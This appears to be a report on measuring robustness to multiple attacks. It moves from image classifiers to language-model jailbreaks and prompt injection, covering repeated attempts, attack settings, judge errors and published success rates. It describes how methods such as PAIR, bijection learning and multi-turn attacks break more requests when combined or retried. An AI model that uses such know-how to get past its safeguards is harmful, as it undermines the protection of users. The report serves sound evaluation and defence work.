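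The result depends on how the tester combines the errors under the separate attacks. In this report's notation, two of the definitions that Dai and colleagues offer are

$$\text{expected error}=\sum_a q_a(1-R_a),\qquad \text{maximum error}=\max_a(1-R_a).$$

The expected error is the success rate of an adversary who picks attacks with fixed probabilities, regardless of the input. The maximum error is the success rate of an adversary who uses the single most effective attack on every input. Both are 30% for Q, but an adversary who chooses the best attack for each input succeeds 90% of the time, and neither summary measures this.

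Dai and colleagues' other definition keeps a separate error for each attack and sets a threshold for each one. They say this can model robustness to the union of the attacks while letting the defender decide how much to sacrifice on each. But Q would pass a test that allowed 30% error under each attack, even though its union error is 90%.

The game can still express union accuracy if K instead contains a single attack that searches all the threat models together. This fits Dai and colleagues' formal definition of an attack as a function that searches a set of allowed changes for the one with the highest loss. With only one attack in K, the expected and maximum errors are the same, and both equal 1 minus union accuracy if the search is perfect.

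### Partial protection

Olivier and Raj (2023) object in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?* that worst-case accuracy ignores partial protection. They imagine a defence that removes 99% of the harmful changes around every input. A strong attack would still reduce its accuracy to 0%, the same as for a model with no defence, and researchers would call it broken. Olivier and Raj argue that the defence might still be useful where changes are harder to make than in research tests, or in combination with another partial defence.

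Adversarial sparsity estimates how hard it is to find a harmful change when the adversary can search only part of the threat model. For ℓ2, the evaluator picks a random direction, allows only full-size changes within a certain angle of it, and finds the smallest angle at which an attack succeeds. For ℓ∞, the evaluator starts from a random pattern in which every number in the image moves up or down by ε. The attack may alter only some of these numbers, taken in a random order, and the evaluator finds how many it needs to succeed. The sparsity is the average of these angles or counts over 100 random starting points, so a higher value means harmful changes are rarer.

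The next table gives some of their CIFAR-10 results. Every model in it had 0% accuracy under attack at both usual budgets.

| Defence | Ordinary accuracy | ℓ2 sparsity (radians) | ℓ∞ sparsity (numbers altered) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 0.180 | 56.8 |
| JPEG compression | 77.1% | 0.161 | 80.9 |
| Spatial smoothing | 74% | 0.147 | 77.7 |
| Feature squeezing | 87.8% | 0.178 | 60.1 |
| Smoothing and squeezing | 74.5% | 0.174 | 86.6 |
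| RICAP, a form of data augmentation | 92.2% | 0.272 | 105 |

The three preprocessing defences did nothing useful against ℓ2 changes, but two of them raised ℓ∞ sparsity considerably. Worst-case accuracy can't show this difference.

Olivier and Raj also relate sparsity to the number of harmful patterns. If k of the possible full-strength ℓ∞ patterns are harmful and randomly distributed, the sparsity for an image of n numbers is roughly $n-\log_2 k$. Removing 99% of the harmful patterns would therefore raise it by only 6.6. JPEG compression raised it by 24, which would mean about 17 million times fewer harmful patterns. That figure is only illustrative, since real harmful changes probably cluster together. But a gradient-based attack still found a harmful change for every image. An adversary who can search efficiently needs only one, so a defence that removes the others doesn't hinder the attack.

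The objection is stronger if the adversary tries changes at random or needs a new one each time, because such an adversary would do worse against the defence that removes 99% of them. If physical conditions rule out most changes, however, the tester can add that restriction to the threat model and measure union accuracy within it, which would show whether the remaining 1% includes any the adversary can use.

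Sparsity is also hard to use for ranking strong defences, because Olivier and Raj calculate it only on inputs where the attack succeeds. Suppose two images have sparsities of 300 and 100, so the mean is 200. If a better defence makes the first image fully robust, the mean falls to 100 even though neither image has become more vulnerable. This may be why, among adversarially trained models, those with higher ℓ∞ accuracy often had lower sparsity. Olivier and Raj conclude that accuracy should probably remain the main measure for comparing strong defences.

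### Measures between the average and the worst case

Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, think most people want something between the two extremes. They consider the loss L(δ) for every change δ within one threat model, where the changes follow a known distribution μ, and define

$$\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mu}\big[L(\delta)^q\big]\Big)^{1/q}.$$

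At q = 1, the measure is the average loss over random changes. As q grows, large losses count for more, and for a smooth loss the measure approaches the worst case. Suppose 99 of 100 equally likely changes give a loss of 0.1 and the other gives a loss of 10. The measure is 0.2 at q = 1, about 1.0 at q = 2, 6.3 at q = 10 and 9.5 at q = 100.

The loss at large values of q is hard to estimate, because random samples rarely include the changes with the highest losses. Rice and colleagues therefore start with random changes and gradually favour those with higher loss, using the gradient to find them. Their estimate is the geometric mean of the losses along the way. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 model at q = 1,000, their method gave an estimate of 4.99, compared with 1.22 from plain random sampling, and used no more steps.

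The table shows their estimates for CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.03. Lower is better.

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Gradient-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
| Random noise | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Adversarial | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

Training on random noise gives the best result at q = 1 and q = 10, but adversarial training is best from q = 100 upwards. A tester who wants a measure between the average and the worst case has to choose q, and that choice can decide which model ranks first.

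It is hard to say what kind of adversary any particular q represents. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) makes a similar criticism, that the parameter has no clear relationship to the robustness of the resulting model. The same formula can be applied to a results table by counting each failure as a loss of 1 and giving the attacks equal weight. Q's score is then

$$0.9\times(1/3)^{1/q},$$

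which is 30% at q = 1, 52% at q = 2 and 81% at q = 10. But no obvious adversary succeeds on 52% of inputs at q = 2.

The number of attempts is easier to interpret. Suppose an adversary picks one of the three attacks at random for each attempt, with repeats allowed. The adversary breaks Q on 30% of inputs with one attempt, 50% with two, 63% with three and 88% with ten. Increasing the number of attempts also moves the result from the average towards the worst case, and a defender can often limit that number.

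*Probabilistically Robust Learning* instead aims for models that withstand most changes rather than all. If "most" means at least two of the three attacks, Q scores 100%, R 90% and P 70%, the reverse of their order on union accuracy. The measure suits random disturbances such as sensor noise, where a rare failure may be acceptable, but not an adversary who looks for that failure. Olivier and Raj cite evidence from that paper that this kind of robustness is largely uncorrelated with robustness to attacks.

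### Budgets that no real adversary has

No known adversary is limited to exactly the union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes at the usual CIFAR-10 budgets.

This criticism is fair for many published unions, but it also applies to averages over the same columns. The solution is to choose budgets that reflect something the adversary needs. For example, if an altered image has to look normal to a moderator, the tester can ask people at what size they begin to notice each kind of change and set the budgets there. The union then represents an adversary who may make any change the moderator won't notice. Without such a reason for the budgets, it is safer to report results at several sets of them.

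Carlini and colleagues ask that the threat model for a security defence realistically describe some adversary, and that authors justify any limits on distance. But they also give reasons for testing the worst case when nobody is attacking. If a system fails once in a billion random situations, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the problem. If a determined search finds no failure, accidental ones are unlikely. For this purpose, the budgets should cover the conditions the system might meet by chance, and they needn't match those of any real adversary.

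### New attacks and blends

Even if all four premises hold, union accuracy is too high if the adversary has attacks that the tester did not include. An adversary can create new attacks by combining old ones. Tramèr and Boneh study combinations that they call affine attacks, in which the adversary uses up to a fraction β of the budget for one kind of change and 1 − β of the budget for another, for any β between 0 and 1. For example, it could rotate an image by up to half the allowed angle and then add noise of up to half the allowed strength.

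For a classifier that adds up weighted features, blending ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞ changes gives no advantage. Let A be the most that the first kind of change can move the classifier's score, and B the most that the second kind can. The effect of each is proportional to its budget, so a blend moves the score by at most

$$\beta A+(1-\beta)B,$$

which is never more than the larger of A and B. Neural networks are not linear, but Tramèr and Boneh extend the result to models that behave linearly close to each input.

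The effect of a rotation isn't proportional to its budget. Suppose rotation lowers the score for the correct class by 4 at full budget and by 3 at half budget, while noise lowers it by 4 and 2. Combining the two at half budget could lower the score by 5, more than either attack alone at full budget. For their artificial task, Tramèr and Boneh prove that blends of ℓ∞ noise with rotations and shifts are stronger than the union even against linear classifiers, under mild conditions on the weights.

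They then tested blends on models that had gone through worst-case training:

| Test | Union accuracy | Accuracy under blends |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, ℓ∞ and rotations with shifts | 83.8% | 62.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and rotations with shifts | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |

An adversary who can blend attacks succeeds on 37.4% of digit images, more than twice the 16.2% implied by union accuracy. Tramèr and Boneh treat the difference in the last row as agreement with their theory, though it amounts to about 31 of the 1,000 test images. These blends all split a single budget between attacks, so an adversary who could use both budgets in full would be at least as strong.

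These results are a reason to test blends, but they don't support returning to an average. The digits model had 89.6% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and 85.6% under rotations with shifts. The average of the two, 87.6%, is even further than union accuracy from the model's 62.6% accuracy under the blend. Including the blend lowers the average to 79.3%, which is still far too high for an adversary who would always use the blend.

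Attacks that nobody has invented yet are a harder problem. In Dai and colleagues' game, a defender may know only some of the attacks in K, or none. Their example is a defender who prepares for changes too small to see and then faces an adversary who puts a visible patch on the image. An average over held-out attacks may estimate accuracy under a typical new attack. But an adversary will use a new attack because it works, so the attacks a defender meets in practice are likely to be more damaging than a typical one.

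### Defences that randomise

Some defences make a random choice each time they classify an input, and union accuracy then depends on whether the adversary acts before or after that choice. Let $z_{i,a,r}$ be 1 if the model withstands attack a on input i when the random draw is r. The two versions are

$$\text{before the draw: }\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\min_a\mathbb{E}_r[z_{i,a,r}],\qquad \text{after the draw: }\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_i\mathbb{E}_r\big[\min_a z_{i,a,r}\big].$$

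Suppose a defence tosses a fair coin to choose between two classifiers. One withstands ℓ∞ attacks on every input but always fails against ℓ1 attacks, and the other does the opposite. Each classifier alone has 0% union accuracy. An adversary who must choose an attack before the toss succeeds half the time, so the defence has 50% accuracy. An adversary who sees the result before choosing always succeeds. A biased coin would help only an adversary who knew about the bias.

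The general rule is to average over anything the adversary can neither choose nor see before it acts, and to take the worst case over whatever it chooses. It is therefore legitimate to average over the coin toss if the adversary acts first, but not over attacks, because the adversary picks the attack.

Carlini and colleagues accept fresh randomness as a legitimate secret if the adversary knows the distribution it comes from. A secret should be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. A fixed random vector that the defence adds to every output fails this test, since an adversary can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the actual one. If the coin in the example were tossed once per device, an adversary could learn which classifier was in use by trying both attacks. Testers should therefore state what they assume the adversary knows about the randomness.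 Carlini and colleagues also suggest fixing the random draw and checking that attacks succeed against the resulting model, because randomness can hide weaknesses from attacks that don't use the gradient.

The 50% figure also holds only if no single change to an input fools both classifiers. If one does, tossing a coin gives no protection on that input. Tramèr and Boneh warn that an ensemble of two classifiers, each robust to one type of change, may be robust to neither type. A tester should look for changes that fool both, for instance by maximising their average loss.

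Even without such a change, repeated attempts remove most of the benefit. If the defence tosses the coin again for every attempt and the adversary can see whether each attempt succeeded, the adversary can submit the same altered image until the defence picks the vulnerable classifier. The adversary succeeds within two attempts 75% of the time and within ten 99.9% of the time. A tester who reports 50% accuracy for this defence should therefore say that the figure is for a single attempt.

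## Language models: several jailbreak methods and repeated attempts

Language models usually choose each word of an answer partly at random, so a model that refuses a harmful request once may answer it on the next try. The number of attempts can therefore matter as much as the choice of attack. Someone also has to judge whether each answer is harmful, and mistakes here distort a union much more than an average.

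### From images to harmful requests

A jailbreak is an attack that gets a language model to answer a request it should refuse. In the results table, each row is now a harmful request, and each column is a jailbreak method or one setting of a method. A 0 means the model gave a harmful answer.

Papers on language models usually report the attack success rate, which is 1 minus robust accuracy. Average accuracy is therefore 1 minus the mean success rate, and worst-attack accuracy is 1 minus the success rate of the most successful single attack. Union accuracy is 1 minus union success, the share of requests that at least one attack breaks. The bounds on union accuracy imply that union success is at least the highest single-attack rate and at most the sum of all the rates.

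Many recent tests concern prompt injection, where the adversary hides an instruction in a web page, an email or other material that the model reads while working for someone else. In these tests, the rows of the table are scenarios instead of requests.

The adversary may rewrite a request completely, so ε has no useful counterpart. The budget is instead the number of attempts, where an attempt is normally one response from the tested model. The counterpart to ordinary accuracy is how often the model refuses undisguised harmful requests.

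### Union coverage and variant sensitivity

Most jailbreak methods have settings that the adversary must choose, and papers often publish the success rate for only one or a few of them. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, propose two measures to go with it. If S(v) is the set of requests that setting v breaks and P is the set of all requests tested, then

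$$\text{union coverage}=\frac{\big|\bigcup_v S(v)\big|}{|P|},\qquad \text{variant sensitivity}=\frac{\text{best rate}-\text{mean rate}}{\text{best rate}}.$$

Union coverage is union success over the settings of one attack. Variant sensitivity is 0 if every setting works equally well, and close to 1 if the best setting is far better than the typical one.

Maple and colleagues tested two attacks, PAIR and bijection learning, on 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection. All the target models were small and open. For PAIR, they used three templates and up to three rounds of conversation. The last column below, calculated from their results, shows what union success would be if the templates succeeded independently of each other.

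| Model | Rounds | Success of each template | Mean | Union | Union if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 19%, 17%, 24% | 20.0% | 48% | 49% |
| Mistral-7B | 2 | 42%, 31%, 47% | 40.0% | 75% | 79% |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 53%, 55%, 69% | 59.0% | 88% | 93% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 28%, 31%, 35% | 31.3% | 66% | 68% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 3 | 61%, 64%, 75% | 66.7% | 93% | 96% |

The templates' successes overlap little more than they would by chance. On Mistral-7B, the best template breaks 69% of requests and the three together break 88%, so reporting only the best template would make the model look much safer than it is. Worst-attack accuracy was a good substitute for union accuracy in Maini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model because the strongest attack broke nearly every input that the other attacks broke.

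Maple and colleagues conclude that the templates are complementary, meaning that each works on different requests. But some of the gap could be luck. Suppose every template had a 30% chance of success on every request. Three templates would break about 66% of requests, and so would three runs of the same template. Maple and colleagues ran each setting once per request, so their results can't separate the two explanations. To do that, a tester would have to run the best template as many times as all the templates combined.

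The results allow one comparison at an equal budget of three responses per request. On Mistral-7B, trying three templates for one round each succeeds on 48% of requests, while trying the best single template for three rounds succeeds on 69%. On Qwen3-0.6B, the figures are 66% and 75%. The 88% union on Mistral-7B needs up to nine responses per request, so part of its lead over 69% comes from a larger budget.

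Bijection learning has 36 settings in these tests, and the gaps are wider.

| Model | Mean | Best setting | Union | Variant sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 15.9% | 81% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.1% | 52% | 85% | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 17% | 43% | 0.84 |

The best setting also differs between models. The setting that broke 81% of requests on Mistral-7B broke only 1% on Llama-3.1-8B. A tester who tuned the attack on Mistral-7B and ran it unchanged on Llama-3.1-8B would have reported 1%, although the 36 settings together broke 43% of requests on that model.

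#### How far variant sensitivity depends on the tester

Like any average, variant sensitivity depends on which settings the tester includes. On Mistral-7B, 15 of the 36 settings never succeeded. Leaving them out raises the mean to 27.3% and lowers variant sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.66, although the attack is no less dangerous. The six most successful settings all belong to one group. Their mean is 65.7% and their variant sensitivity is only 0.19, and at least one of them succeeds on 95% of requests.

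The measure is more useful for reading papers that propose attacks. Maple and colleagues compare an attack with a best rate of 80% and a variant sensitivity of 0.8 to one with a best rate of 50% and a sensitivity of 0.2. The first attack has a mean rate of 16% and the second has a mean rate of 40%. An adversary who has to guess a setting should prefer the second attack, but one who can first try the settings on a few requests should prefer the first.

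### Attempts as a budget

Suppose each attempt on request i succeeds with probability $p_i$, independently of the others. After N attempts, the expected share of requests broken is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\big[1-(1-p_i)^N\big].$$

The next table applies this to three invented models, each with a mean success rate of 1% per attempt.

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
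|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every request | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 100% |
| 2% on half of the requests, 0% on the rest | 1% | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| 100% on one request in a hundred, 0% on the rest | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A mean rate therefore gives only an upper bound on the curve, which for a given mean is highest when every request is equally hard. Extra attempts on an easy request add little, because one of the first few has usually succeeded already.

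Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, models how the difficulty of requests shapes this curve. If a request's chance of success per attempt is $e^{-E}$, the difficulty E varies between requests roughly as a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(-N e^{-E})\big].$$

Earlier papers fitted a power law to such curves, which would let a tester extrapolate from a small budget to a large one. Biroli argues that the exponent changes as N grows. Under Biroli's formula, the unbroken share eventually falls faster than any power law, so a power law fitted to the first 100 attempts would overstate the tested model's safety at 10,000. Biroli reports that the new formula, fitted to at most 100 attempts, predicts the results at 10,000. The evidence comes from five open models with 3 to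 9 billion parameters and two automated judges. The formula assumes independent attempts, so it does not cover an adversary who learns from each refusal.

The fitted curves for different models can cross. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, μ is 2.75 and σ is 1.89, while for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct they are 3.07 and 0.55. These values imply that one attempt succeeds on about 20% of requests for the Llama model and 5% for the Qwen model. After 100 attempts, the figures are about 86% and 97%. The Llama model has more requests that are easy to jailbreak, but also more that are very hard. A test with one attempt can therefore give the opposite order from a test with a hundred. The two models can't be ranked from these figures, because Biroli set the strength of the attack separately for each.

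### What published reports show

The second update to the International AI Safety Report (2025) says that, in general, sophisticated attackers could still get past safeguards about half of the time with ten attempts. Several reports on individual models now give success rates for more than one number of attempts. The last column of the next table shows the ceiling described above, calculated from the success rate at one attempt.

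| Model and test | One attempt | Larger budget | If all scenarios were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong prompt injections | 4.7% | 33.6% at 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, same test | 4.7% | 63% at 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 78.6% at 200 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5, indirect prompt injection | 0.2% | 2.0% at 15 | 3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same test as Opus 5 | 3.1% | 20.0% at 15 | 38% |

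The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures from VentureBeat. The last two rows come from Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. Every measured rate is below the equal-difficulty figure, as expected if difficulty varies. For Opus 4.5 at 100 attempts, the gap is 36 points, so a reader could not have predicted the 63% from the 4.7% alone.

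These rows do not show a trend from one Claude model to the next, because the tests differ. Attack success also depends on the kind of task. Attacks on Opus 4.6 had a 0% success rate over 200 attempts in a coding test, but 78.6% in computer use, where the model operates a graphical interface. Safeguards lowered the computer-use rate to 57.1%.

#### Share of attempts and share of scenarios

The Opus 5 card also reports tests in which an automated attacker makes 200 attempts on each of 40 coding scenarios. Anthropic gives the share of attempts that succeeded, which is a mean, and the number of scenarios with at least one success, which is a union over attempts. The probes in the table are an extra safeguard that inspects what the model is about to read. All rows are for models using extended thinking.

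| Model | Attempts, no probes | Scenarios, no probes | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |

The attacker broke almost a third of the scenarios against Opus 5, although only 0.56% of attempts succeeded. For Mythos 5, turning the probes on reduced the number of successes from about 36 in 8,000 attempts to about 33, but the number of broken scenarios rose by three. These differences could easily be due to chance. With the probes on, a smaller share of attempts succeeded against Sonnet 5 than against Opus 5, but the attacker broke one more scenario.

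In computer use, Opus 5 had a similar share of successful attempts, 0.54%, but all of them were in one of the 14 scenarios, where about 15 of 200 attempts succeeded. A developer would respond differently to one weak scenario than to 13, but the share of successful attempts doesn't show which it has.

Which figure matters depends on whether failed attempts have consequences for the attacker. Union accuracy assumes, among other things, that they don't. Anthropic describes its test as deliberately generous to the attacker, who optimises against the test scenarios and gets many tries, whereas in practice each failure raises the chance of detection. The share of attempts that succeed comes closer to the real risk as the consequences of failure become more serious.

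With a large enough attack budget, the union can no longer be used to rank models. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model failed at least once. With 15 attacks, the differences between models are still large. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports measurements by the security company Gray Swan, in which prompt injection succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, and 94.3% of the time against the worst.

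#### Reports that use another budget or none

OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a single robustness score of 0.963, according to VentureBeat, with no breakdown by number of attempts. Subtracting the score from 1 gives a failure rate of 3.7%, which isn't comparable with the identical share of attempts that succeeded against Opus 5 in Anthropic's browser test without safeguards. OpenAI's score covers known attacks, while Anthropic used attacks by professional testers in 129 browser environments, with ten attempts in each.

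FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, measures the attack budget in dollars. It ran 1,500 attacks on each of four models to look for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Finding the first one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol after spending the equivalent of $14,200.

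This measure is close to worst-attack accuracy, since a single attack has to work on most of the requests. It suits an adversary who buys or copies a ready-made jailbreak, but it can miss a model that fails on different requests under different attacks. By the same threshold, none of the three PAIR templates that Maple and colleagues used on Mistral-7B was a universal jailbreak. The best template broke 69% of requests, although the three together broke 88%.

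An adversary can also use its budget on a conversation with several turns, where each message can build on the last answer. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports tests that Cisco, which sells security products, ran on 15 closed models. Anthropic's models were the strongest against single messages, with attack success rates in the low single digits, but their rates rose to between 11% and 16% over several turns. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a relatively high rate for single messages but the lowest rate over several turns, about 8%. For more than half of the models, the two rates differed by at least 15 percentage points. Reporting only one of the tests therefore leaves out results that could change how the models rank.

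### Why a union magnifies judging errors

With an image classifier, the tester can tell for certain whether an attack succeeded by comparing the predicted class with the correct one. A language model's answer has no correct label for harmfulness, so the tester relies on a judge, usually another language model or a set of rules, whose mistakes may produce a false 0 in the results table.

Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, and its errors are independent. On a model that never gives a harmful answer, the mean success rate over 36 settings would be 2%. But the probability that the judge flags at least one of the 36 answers to a request is

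$$1-0.98^{36}\approx 52\%.$$

Union success would therefore be about 52% for a perfectly safe model. With 200 attempts per request, it would be 98%.

Missed harmful answers matter less in a union than in a mean. If the judge misses 10% of harmful answers, the mean success rate falls by a tenth, but a request with three harmful answers is missed only once in a thousand cases, assuming the judge's errors are independent. Judging errors therefore mostly make a union overstate the adversary's success.

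The worst plausible case is that the judge's errors are independent across columns. If the judge errs because of how a request is worded, it may make the same mistake in every column, and the union would then contain no more errors than a single column. Maple and colleagues' results are also somewhat reassuring. On Llama-3.1-8B, their judge flagged none of the 2,400 answers under 24 of the bijection settings, where a 2% error rate would have produced about 48 flags. The answers under the other 12 settings may be harder to judge, and a 2% error rate there would account for 24 of the 97 answers it flagged. A person could read all 97 in an afternoon to find out how many were flagged wrongly.

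In some prompt-injection tests, such as Anthropic's browser test, a program checks whether the injected instruction took effect, so making many attempts carries less risk of false successes.

### Eight attacks, three judging procedures

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how much the judge can change a result. They ran eight attacks on three open models with 50 harmful requests and applied three judging procedures:

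1. Keyword matching counts an answer as a success if it contains none of a list of refusal phrases.
2. A trained classifier gives each answer a risk score, and a score above 0.5 counts as a success.
3. Another language model, Qwen3-30B, follows the instructions of StrongREJECT, an existing scoring method. A refusal scores zero. Otherwise the model rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5. Under the published rule, ratings of 3 and 4 count as a success, and two ratings of 3 do not.

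The first two columns of figures below are means over all three models. The other columns give each model's mean over eight attacks, calculated from the published rates.

| Procedure | Eight attacks | With unmodified requests | Llama 2-7B | Qwen3-8B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 68.3% | 62.1% | 44.8% | 73.5% | 86.8% |
| Trained classifier | 20.0% | 17.9% | 14.8% | 17.8% | 27.5% |
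| Qwen3-30B | 26.8% | 24.7% | 10.0% | 23.3% | 47.3% |

Adding unmodified requests to the eight attacks changes the mean again, because they act as a ninth attack that rarely works. Both averages are legitimate, but they measure different things.

All three procedures rank the models in the same order, with Llama 2 the hardest to break and Vicuna the easiest. The ranking of the attacks varies much more. Attacks using low-resource languages came first under keyword matching, with 96.0% success, and last under Qwen3-30B, with 2.7%. Nguyen and colleagues read Vicuna's final answers to these attacks and found that 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such an answer as a success because it contains no refusal, even though it doesn't help the adversary.

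The judges differ in more than strictness. DeepInception, another of the attacks, had a success rate of 0% under the classifier and 37.3% under Qwen3-30B. Qwen3-30B may itself be biased, because it also helped to write the prompts for PAP, the attack with the highest success rate when Qwen3-30B was the judge. Nguyen and colleagues have not checked any of the three judges against independent human labels, so their results show that the choice of judge affects the measured success rate, but not which judge is right.

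The range of union success rates consistent with the published results also depends on the judge. For Llama 2, the rate at which at least one of the eight attacks succeeds must be 92% or higher when judged by keyword matching, but between 30% and 80% when judged by Qwen3-30B.

#### Changing the number of attempts

Nguyen and colleagues then changed the budgets of two attacks on Vicuna. In the main test, DeepInception had one response per request and rewriting had up to 25. Under Qwen3-30B, DeepInception's success rate was 32% and rewriting's was 64%. When each attack had at most five responses, DeepInception's rate rose to 66% and rewriting's fell to 16%. The budget alone may not explain the reversal, because rewriting also went from five starting points to one.

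Llama 2 also received the 50 requests unmodified, 100 times each. In the main test, with one response each, none had succeeded under any judging procedure. With 100 responses each, the success rate was 100% under keyword matching, 80% under the classifier, 50% under Qwen3-30B and about 42% under an informal reading of the answers.

Even the lowest of these figures is higher than the 30% achieved by DeepInception, the best of the eight attacks on Llama 2 under Qwen3-30B. The comparison is unfair to DeepInception, which had one response per request, but it shows that a method with a large budget can appear effective even if it only repeats the request.

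### Conditions for a fair comparison

Comparisons between two models or two attacks should use the same number of attempts per request. The ranking can change with the number of attempts, so it is better to report results for several numbers of attempts than for one. Nguyen and colleagues recommend also testing the unmodified requests with the same number of attempts, so that readers can separate the effect of the attack from the effect of repetition. Attacks given the same number of attempts can still require different amounts of computation, because some use other models or long computations to prepare each prompt. Testers should report this separately.

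The judge's error rate should be measured on the kind of answers that decide the result. If the tester picks the most harmful-looking answer out of a hundred, an error rate from ordinary single answers is not enough. The error rate should also be measured separately for each attack, since a judge that mistakes translations for harmful answers favours one method over the others. For a union of attacks, a practical check is to have a person confirm at least one harmful answer for every request counted as broken. The final judge should not be a model that guided the attack, because the attack may have learned to exploit that model's errors.

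Finally, testers have to state the attack set, including every setting they tried and how they chose the attacks. The attacks in the Opus 5 card's indirect prompt-injection test, for example, came from a competition against several models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Anthropic warns that Gemini's results are not directly comparable. Anthropic also tested its own models without extra safeguards but tested the others through their public services, which may include safeguards. Running the same fixed attacks on every model removes one source of unfairness, but it can favour a model whose developer has already trained against them. An adaptive attacker avoids that problem but makes different attempts on each model, so testers should then also state the attacker's method, training and budget.
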